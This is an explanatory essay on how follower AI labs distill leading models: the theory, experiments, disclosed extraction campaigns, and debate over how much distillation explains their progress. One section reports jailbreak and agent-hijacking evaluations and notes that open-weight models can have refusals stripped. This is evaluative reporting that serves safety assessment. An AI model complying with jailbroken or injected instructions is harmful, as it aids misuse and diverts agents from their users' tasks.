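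The technical reports support only a weaker version of the claim. Z.AI used DeepSeek's designs for attention but trained its own base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot continued training its own Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens. Both companies therefore did a lot of pre-training, whatever they borrowed. Borrowing a design can still save work. Z.AI needed 20 billion tokens to adapt its model to sparse attention, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion. After visiting Chinese laboratories, Lambert said DeepSeek's researchers "set the direction, but aren't set up to win economically", according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026).

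Waiting for a whole new base could be slow. DeepSeek took 16 months after V3 to release V4, so a follower that started needing a new base at a random point in between would have waited eight months on average, longer than the entire 24-week project in the example.

Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, has said that its Composer 2 model is based on Kimi, another follower's model, Fortune reports. Cursor lacks a leading laboratory's resources but has detailed data on how programmers use its product, so post-training someone else's model is a sensible choice.

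AI Proem's sources also say that followers have to wait to buy some data. A leader might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled examples and get one or two months of exclusive use, after which followers could buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. This is also unverified, but if it happens, the exclusive period sets a minimum lag for followers that better engineering can't shorten.

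### When the leader changes its goal

The main risk of following is that the leader will have released newer models by the time the follower is ready. If leaders release a model every 51 days, they will release about three more during a 24-week project. At the old interval of 213 days, they would have released fewer than one on average. Leaders can also delay a release, so that followers act on an even older signal.

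More releases do not necessarily mean a new training goal, and agentic coding has stayed valuable long enough for the followers that pursued it to benefit. They did less well when the leaders moved from reasoning to agentic coding. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview on SemiAnalysis's reasoning tests in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic made Claude Code generally available. The reasoning work was still useful, since GLM-5's RL begins with reasoning, but it was no longer enough to match what customers were buying from the leaders.

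When the goal changes, a follower can reuse its training software and many of its environments, but it may have to gather a completely different kind of task. Kourabi and Patel saw Anthropic and OpenAI expanding into biology, where one experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days. A year spent learning to turn GitHub projects into coding tasks would do little to help a follower run a laboratory.

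## How does distillation pass on a leader's abilities?

In the invented lag budget, starting with examples from a stronger model saved the follower five weeks. Training on such examples is a form of distillation. How much the follower's model (the student) can learn from the stronger model (the teacher) depends on which of the teacher's outputs it gets. The original method needs the teacher's probability for every possible answer, but a leader's customers usually get only text.

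### The original method

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a way for a company to compress its own models. The company could train one very large network, or average the predictions of several, and then transfer what they had learned to a "student" network small enough to run cheaply. The paper's main insight was that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of a carrot. A student trained only on the correct label, "BMW", would not learn this difference from the photograph.

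A network first gives each possible answer a score, z, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all possible answers)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, so that unlikely answers have more influence on training. The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

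loss = w × T² × S + (1 − w) × H

S is −Σ p ln q, summed over all possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's, both at temperature T. It is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly. H is −ln q for the correct answer alone, with the student's temperature at 1. The weight w sets the balance between S and H, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when H counted for much less than S. The factor T² compensates for raising the temperature, which weakens the training signal from S by roughly the same factor.

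Suppose a teacher model and a student model have to continue the phrase "the cat slept on the", with a vocabulary of only three words. The teacher's logits for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 3, 0 and 1.

| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 86.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| sofa | 11.7% | 4.2% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
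| moon | 1.6% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 23.1% |

If the correct word is "mat", H is 0.17 for the student and would be 0.14 for the teacher, so the student looks almost as good. But the student gives "moon" a higher probability than "sofa" as a place for a cat to sleep. Training on H alone would lower the probabilities of both words, although the student's probability for "sofa" is already too low. At a temperature of 2, S is 0.92, and its minimum is 0.83. Reducing S raises the probability of "sofa" and lowers that of "moon". With a w of 0.9, the whole loss is about 3.33.

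Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the smaller network that made 146 errors was trained without any protection against overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples).

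A second experiment shows more clearly how much information the teacher's probabilities contain. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### When the student gets only text

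A language model produces probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every position in a text, so a developer with access to them can apply the same loss at every token. Outside customers normally don't have this access. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation in the original sense is impossible with models sold through an API, because they don't expose the necessary information. The follower sees only the token that the teacher chose, so the loss at that position reduces to −ln q for that token, which is the loss used in ordinary SFT.

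In the example, the teacher would usually write "mat", so the student would not learn that "sofa" was a reasonable alternative. A follower that repeated the request 100 times would see "sofa" about 12 times, and SFT on all 100 answers would teach the student roughly the same preferences as the full probabilities at a temperature of 1. But those 100 requests would give only a rough estimate for one position, and a long answer has thousands. SFT on a teacher's text therefore provides a much noisier signal than training on the full probabilities, and followers compensate with large numbers of examples.

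### What followers use a teacher for

The simplest use of a teacher is to have it write worked solutions for the student to imitate. A follower can also collect its reasoning traces, or records of it working as an agent, which show the tools it called, what they returned and what it did next. The teacher can also clean up existing training data by rewriting or filtering it, or grade the student's attempts during RL, and neither of these uses requires the student to imitate it.

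In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that the most important use is in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where examples from a stronger model introduce reasoning behaviour that later training builds on. The benefit is greatest when a follower enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A follower could build a reasonable first dataset by collecting some physics problems and getting solutions from a leader's model. Finding the problems may be harder than getting the solutions, since these datasets contain around a million prompts.

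Agent records have been especially valuable recently. Interconnects wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 handled agentic work in a way no other model quite matched, though it expected this advantage to fade within months. By contrast, several companies' models can clean data adequately, so a follower that loses access to one leader's model can easily use another for data cleaning, which accounts for much of what people call distillation.

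Grading is the most disputed use of a leader's model. The analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during RL and matters more as a result. Lambert replied that model graders are too unreliable to help much and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable this way.

Whether Lambert is right about cost depends on the task. Lambert was writing about Fable 5, and the estimates here use Anthropic's listed prices for the later Fable 5.2. DeepSeek's main RL run for R1-Zero produced about five million answers. If each had 8,000 tokens, having Fable 5.2 read them all would cost $320,000, and having it write a 500-token verdict on each would cost another $100,000. A well-funded follower could pay that, although a program can check mathematical answers for almost nothing. For five million agentic attempts of a million tokens each, it would cost $40 million just to have Fable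 5.2 read them. So Lambert is probably right about long agentic tasks, which are the ones where a follower would most want a good grader.

### Why traces are worth more than answers

The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it gives the student at most ten bits of information. The teacher's reasoning trace gives it far more to imitate. On mathematics competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, and the student can train on every one. The trace also shows which approaches the teacher tried, when it gave up on them and how it checked its work.

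A student model trained only on final answers has to work out how to reach them, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is poor at teaching that. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on a leader's outputs without the reasoning. This is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but leaders evidently value reasoning traces too, since many hide or summarise them.

### What the experiments found

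DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration along with R1. It used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models on them, using SFT and no RL. The table gives results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained this way, in billions of parameters (B), and for a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained with RL instead. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems.

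| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RL only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

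The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on the AIME with about a twentieth of its parameters. It also scored far higher than the same base model trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of RL. A follower with a limited budget would have done better to distill a good reasoning model than to repeat DeepSeek's RL on a model of that size.

The advantage is sometimes smaller. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's experiment with a similar one by the French company Mistral. Averaged over several benchmarks, distillation beat RL by 13 points in DeepSeek's experiment but by less than two in Mistral's.

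Researchers had already shown that distillation could work on a closed reasoning model. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had been trying to reproduce OpenAI's o1 using tree search. By late November 2024 they had taken a shortcut by collecting long solutions from the o1 series itself. Their student model was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a large Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. They trained it first on ordinary solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in more detailed steps, and then on tens of thousands of distilled examples.

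The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. With similar amounts of reasoning, o1-preview solved 12 and o1-mini solved 21. Huang and colleagues describe this as surpassing o1-preview, but a difference of one problem means little. They also give no score for the student before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the result came from o1 and how much from Alibaba's already strong model. Still, a university group had roughly matched o1-preview ten weeks after its release, and two months before DeepSeek published R1. The researchers believed that other groups were using the same shortcut without admitting it, and worried that young researchers would learn to copy rather than think from first principles.

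The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning traces. In each, they varied one step, generated 31,600 examples, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. With mathematics questions, the student averaged 41.6% when the teacher was R1 and 44.2% when it was QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B by eight points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on another science test. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced a student that averaged 30.6%.

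QwQ and the student both came from Alibaba, so QwQ's way of writing may have been easier for the student to learn, though the experiment did not test this. Whatever the reason, a follower can't choose a teacher from a leaderboard and has to use some compute to try several.

Guha and colleagues also found that removing answers that seemed wrong did not help. In mathematics, students trained on answers that a GPT model had checked did slightly worse than students trained on a random selection. This supports the idea that a student learns mainly from how the teacher works through a problem, and less from whether the teacher's answer is right. They also found that a follower short of good questions could instead collect 16 different answers to each one.

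The researchers combined the best choices from each step into a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The resulting 7B model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model. Neither was trained with reinforcement learning. The newer model had 50% more training examples and started from a different model, but much of the improvement probably came from better questions and a better-suited teacher.

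### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Two years earlier, distillation from a leader had looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Most of this data came from conversations users had posted online. The results seemed excellent at first, because crowd workers in blind comparisons rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

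On standard tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the students were no better than before, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both explained a machine-learning algorithm with an introduction followed by a list, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong.

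But imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked even then. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take either a vast amount of varied data or a much better base model.

Followers later got both stronger base models and more data. Qwen2.5 was a far stronger starting point than Meta's first LLaMA models, which the 2023 study used. Interconnects puts OLMo 3's SFT dataset at 20 billion tokens, over 130 times the largest amount in the 2023 study. Reasoning traces were also new, and they are most useful in mathematics and programming, where method matters more than factual knowledge.

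The older finding still holds for knowledge. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME but well below it on graduate-level science questions. When Huang and colleagues trained a general 72B model on translated and original mathematics traces, its score on one set of general requests rose from 77.2 to 87.2, but its accuracy on a Chinese test of facts fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Distillation seems good at teaching a model to use what it knows but poor at adding knowledge that its pre-training left out.

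### Where learning from text falls short

Small students absorb less, as DeepSeek's results show, and a stronger teacher does not necessarily help them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes pre-training distillation experiments in which better teachers improved the student up to a point, but still better ones made it worse. The best teacher also depended on how much training the student got. This capacity gap between teacher and student may be another reason QwQ taught a 7B model better than R1 did. It should matter less to a follower such as Moonshot, whose models are very large.

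Another weakness, known as exposure bias, affects students of any size. In SFT, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote. After training, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and its training data may not have included examples of how to recover from them.

Exposure bias gets much worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. On average, it will spend about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course, and about 368 steps of a 1,000-step task. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, those averages would be 0.1 steps and 1 step. Real models sometimes recover, and reasoning traces help because they include the teacher's mistakes and corrections. But the student's mistakes may be quite different from the teacher's.

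RL avoids exposure bias because the model practises on its own attempts. For the same reason, a follower cannot use a leader's outputs as a substitute for RL. A teacher's successful attempt does not show which of the student's own habits lead to success. Interconnects points out that generating attempts takes up most of the compute in RL, and that another model's attempts can't replace the student's own. A distilled dataset can give RL a better starting point, but the follower must still generate millions of attempts on its own chips.

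### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines practice on the student's own attempts with detailed guidance from a teacher. The student writes an answer. The teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Training uses the difference:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

In the three-word example, at a temperature of 1, a student that wrote "moon" would get an advantage of −2.0, so training would make "moon" less likely. "Sofa" would get +1.0, and "mat" would get almost zero because the two models give it nearly the same probability. This method gives feedback on every token, whereas RL often gives a single reward for a whole answer. Averaging the advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, and reversing the sign gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the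 student is from the teacher and is 0.16 in this example.

Followers now use this method to combine several specialised models into one. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), many of them at Xiaomi, started with a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They trained it with SFT, then used RL to train three copies separately, one each for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The SFT model, now the student, attempted questions from all three fields, and the matching specialist scored each attempt.

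On a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level, on-policy distillation reached 0.94. Training one model with RL in all three fields at once reached 0.88, and SFT on the specialists' answers reached 0.82. SFT matched the specialist at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where an attempt could involve up to 50 rounds of tool use. This would be expected if exposure bias does more harm on longer tasks.

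The method also works on large models. When Ma and colleagues applied it to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the student matched or beat its specialised teachers on five of seven benchmarks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, and that Xiaomi discarded the tokens with the largest differences. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a model of about 250 billion parameters, and cites similar recipes from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Xiaomi.

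A follower can't use this method with a typical closed model, because the teacher has to score text that the student wrote. A chat API returns new text but doesn't report how likely the model would have been to write the text the customer sent. Anyone running an open-weight model can give it any text and see the probability it assigns to each token. The simplest version also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often don't.

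Song and Zheng describe partial substitutes for teachers that provide only text. In one, a model compares the teacher's answer with the student's, writes a list of criteria based on the differences, and rewards the student for meeting them. The student still learns from its own attempts, but the feedback applies to a whole answer and is much less precise.

Access to the teacher's probabilities does not guarantee that distillation will work, either. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from the same family. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%, whereas the original specialist had raised it to 65.3%. In a version of the method that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%. The larger model's probabilities were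 too different from the student's, with a divergence of 0.19 at the start, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

This is one experiment with one recipe, and Song and Zheng discuss several ways of preparing a teacher for an unfamiliar student. They report that even a strong teacher's guidance can become unreliable after a student makes a mistake, because the teacher has to continue from reasoning it would never have produced. For now, on-policy distillation seems to be mainly a way for a follower to combine abilities it has already developed. A stronger model's text is more useful earlier in training. Ma and colleagues themselves used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write answers for SFT on instruction following.

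### Habits, names and safeguards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model to predict everything in its examples, including phrasing habits that the follower didn't intend to copy. According to Lambert, this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. Words that often appear together in the training text become likely to appear together in the student's output, and these can include the teacher's name.

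When a model calls itself Claude, that is weak evidence of deliberate distillation. The model could have picked up the name from ordinary web pages, which is how DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers got into its pre-training data. The developer of a model that gives the right name may still have used Claude, since removing the name from a dataset is easy.

Safeguards may carry over much less reliably. Anthropic claims that models distilled from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its protections against misuse. A follower that wants programming ability will collect programming examples, and few of those contain a refusal. Leaders also screen requests and answers with classifiers, which are programs separate from the model, so the student may never see an example of what they block.

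A follower can also decide which of a leader's values to replace. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions.

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested the same model before and after distillation. After training on mathematics traces, its average score on 600 safety questions fell from 94.3% to 93.0%. It improved slightly on one of the three sets of questions and fell from 92% to 86.5% on another. The improvement seems to have come from longer reasoning. On a question about keeping an electric bicycle in the corridor of a building, the original model's answer covered only theft and omitted the danger of fire, while the trained model's answer was safer. Distillation without any safety examples did little harm here, but the student already had safeguards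 from Alibaba's post-training, which a follower starting from a base model would lack.

Tests of finished follower models have found much larger weaknesses. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task.

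Although CAISI's announcement included a boast from the US commerce secretary about American dominance, DeepSeek's own tests of the original R1 support CAISI's findings. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25% to 86%, compared with a rise from 11% to 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 9% to 12% for o1. With DeepSeek's external filter on, R1's share under jailbreaks was only 4%. That filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights has to build a similar one.

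Newer followers have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.AI's model refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a public jailbreak. CAISI also tried to hijack the model as an agent using publicly known attacks, and none worked. But when the testers stated no malicious purpose, the model never refused to develop working attacks on software as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

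These results support Anthropic's claim that followers' models have weaker safeguards, but they don't show that distillation is the cause. CAISI tested the American models with their external classifiers running and GLM-5.2 without any, so part of the difference comes from how companies run their models. DeepSeek's results suggest that safeguards can weaken without a leader's involvement. V3 and R1 share a base model, yet jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers to 36% for V3 and 86% for R1. GLM-5.2's advantage over other Chinese models suggests that a follower's own safety training makes a substantial difference.

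Even if a follower copied a leader's refusals perfectly, it could not guarantee that they would last after it released the model's weights. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can modify it to remove its refusals, so CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

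## How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation?

Experiments with R1 and Qwen show that distillation can improve a model a great deal, but they don't show how much it has improved the followers' own products. Most of the public evidence on that is the leaders' counts of requests they attribute to followers. These counts are large and growing, but they are hard to convert into a share of the followers' progress, and well-informed people disagree about whether distillation is central to that progress or a fairly small part of it.

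### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and Claude's reply, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had worked through resellers and used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

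On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter said people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much higher. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran for the whole period.

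| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. DeepSeek's total is half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, during which DeepSeek made 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime without giving a count for either. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had set up its own reseller of American models through a shell company, probably to collect such records.

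The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. But they still show that Anthropic detected more exchanges per day. Even if all 28.8 million of the earlier exchanges fell in May or later, at least 122 million must have come in the eight weeks after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period the letter covers. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude, or Anthropic got better at recognising Alibaba's accounts, or both.

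On 30 September, OpenAI also said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign against its reasoning models. It linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI had earlier told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models, according to Just Security. Google has disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reasoning traces, but did not name a company.

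The Chinese response has mostly been to defend distillation in general. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not reply to questions from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, after the June letter. It quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later. Fudan University (2026) likewise describes distillation as a widely accepted technique. Whether distillation is legitimate is a fair question, but it is separate from how much distillation helped.

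### From exchanges to tokens

In Interconnects, Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so 16 million exchanges would total 160 to 400 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's SFT dataset, and Lambert thought a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable. It is also 25 to 62 times the 6.4 billion tokens of SFT data that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1.

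CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed R1's dataset by "orders of magnitude". A third would be 53 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, or about one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also very unequal. MiniMax would have had 130 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have come to at most 3.75 billion, less than it had already used for R1. Lambert expected so little data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had been running an experiment.

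The same calculation for September gives 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba alone would have had at least 1.5 trillion, which is 75 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset and a tenth of the text Moonshot used to continue the pre-training of Kimi K2. It is hard to believe that Alibaba used all of that as SFT examples.

The higher estimates may count the same text many times, because an agent sends its whole history to the model again at every step. Suppose an agent works for 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last 50,000, so the average is 25,500, slightly above the top of Lambert's range. Without the repeated text, the session contains only 50,000 tokens, or 1,000 per exchange. If every exchange in the February total came from sessions like this, the followers would have collected 16 billion tokens of distinct text, a little less than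 Olmo 3's dataset. The campaigns concentrated on agentic work, so the true figure could be closer to 16 billion than to 400 billion.

### Why volume is a poor guide to benefit

The counts also combine very different uses of Claude. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba collected reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used them for SFT on three generations of Qwen models. It also had Claude help build RL environments and the software for developing its models. Over ten days in June, Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. Almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

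Any answer that Moonshot relayed without saving would have added nothing to its next model. But if Claude wrote a difficult programming task with a reliable test, a follower's model could attempt that one task thousands of times in RL.

Forwarded requests could be especially useful when a company does save them. Lambert points out that good prompts can be harder to find than good answers, and real customers supply realistic ones for free. Xiaomi also ran its users' coding sessions through Claude to make training data. Most of the requests to Claude began as a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to attract such sessions. Forwarding could also have distorted comparisons between models, since anyone testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service while Moonshot was forwarding requests might have been testing Claude. Anthropic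 does not claim that this affected any benchmark.

More data also brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. A company that already has that much good data on a skill should not expect ten times the data to bring ten times the benefit.

The companies that extracted the most are not the closest to the frontier, which suggests that volume is not the main influence on progress. MiniMax had almost four times Moonshot's count in February and nearly 90 times DeepSeek's, but its June model trailed the frontier by 9.8 months, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 and DeepSeek's August update by 6.2. In the September figures, Alibaba had more than six times Moonshot's count, but its Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly below Kimi K3 and came out a month later. These companies also differ in budget, staff and much else, so the comparison cannot rule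 out a large benefit from distillation.

CNAS instead argues from the companies' behaviour. It thinks capable firms in a very competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they put so much effort into something that was not worthwhile. This is a good reason to think the benefit exceeds the cost, but the cost may be small. At Anthropic's listed prices for Fable 5.2, 1.5 trillion tokens would cost Alibaba $12 million if they were all input and $60 million if they were all output. Followers also spend less by sharing subscriptions, and Anthropic says some accounts used stolen cards. Alibaba could easily afford $60 million for a modest improvement, although getting caught would also harm it.

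### The case that distillation is central

The strongest public position comes from a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models, issued in September 2026 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and believe that the Chinese government probably knows about it. Anthropic had made a weaker claim in February, writing that the followers' advances depended "in significant part" on American models.

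The agencies say they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is a weak basis, for the reasons above. But they may know more than they published. They list the models DeepSeek used as teachers and the skills it wanted, with labels such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "coach/assistant capabilities" that sound like entries from a company's own training records. Someone who had seen such records could judge how important the data was much better than an outsider could.

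There is also a good case for distillation's importance that does not depend on secret evidence. As CNAS explains, supervised fine-tuning on a leader's answers helps a model solve more problems during reinforcement learning, which gives it more successes to learn from. The improved model can then write better data for the next round of pre-training. If its developer releases the weights, other followers can distill it too, and their gains would not appear in any leader's count. Using a leader's model to make data also frees the followers' scarce chips for other work.

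Some Chinese researchers seem to agree that the dependence is real. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS also notes that China's industry for expert-written data and RL environments is relatively undeveloped, so Chinese companies may be getting from American models what American developers buy from suppliers. This argument is weaker if Kourabi and Patel are right that Surge AI sells to Moonshot and Z.AI.

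### The case that followers do most of the work themselves

Lambert thinks distillation matters mainly in SFT, which provided most of the improvement over the base model when developers did little RL. He argues that RL now accounts for more of a model's final ability, so distillation accounts for a smaller share, and he expects that share to keep falling. He says a follower that has distilled a first dataset still has "a ton of work" to do before its model is as good as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It has to generate and filter more examples, then run RL at length.

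Lambert also doubts that followers need the leaders' best models. In the OpenThoughts experiments, for example, a smaller model was a better teacher than R1. If an open-weight model is as good a teacher as Claude, losing access to Claude would not slow a follower much.

Lambert made these arguments before Anthropic's September report, which undermines one of them. Lambert had discounted the use of Claude in RL partly because Anthropic had described very few such requests. Anthropic has since accused Z.AI of using Claude to judge its models' outputs and to write tasks, solutions and tests, and Xiaomi of using Claude to produce data for both SFT and RL. The followers still have to run RL on their own chips, but if Claude wrote the tasks and marked some of the answers, part of the improvement from RL is due to Claude.

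Even so, most of the extraction Anthropic describes collected reasoning traces for SFT, as Lambert expected. Anthropic says it has distilled its own models under controlled conditions and found "significant uplift" in coding, agentic work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the followers collected. It does not say how large the uplift was or how much of it would have remained after extensive RL. Those details could help settle the question.

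### Did Fable 5 help to train Kimi K3?

NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3 because there was too little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. eWeek reports that Fable 5 was under restrictions from 12 June.

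Moonshot could have collected enough data even in those first three days. At its average rate of 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have collected 750,000 exchanges, or 7.5 to 19 billion tokens by Lambert's method. That is more tokens than DeepSeek's SFT dataset for R1 contained.

Training on the data would not have taken long either. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter used. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. A comment on *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* guesses that the number is perhaps 65 billion. With 65 billion parameters in use, training on 10 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would finish in under three hours.

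The later steps make the claim doubtful. If Moonshot had added Fable 5's answers at the start of post-training, it would have had to repeat its RL and testing in about a month. It could more easily have used them in a short final round of SFT, or to train one specialist model whose skills it then merged into Kimi K3. So the dates show that Fable 5 could not have influenced most of Kimi K3's pre-training and probably didn't have a large influence on the finished model, but Moonshot may well have used some of Fable 5's outputs. The agencies describe what Moonshot extracted, while Lambert was judging how much difference it made, so they could both be right.

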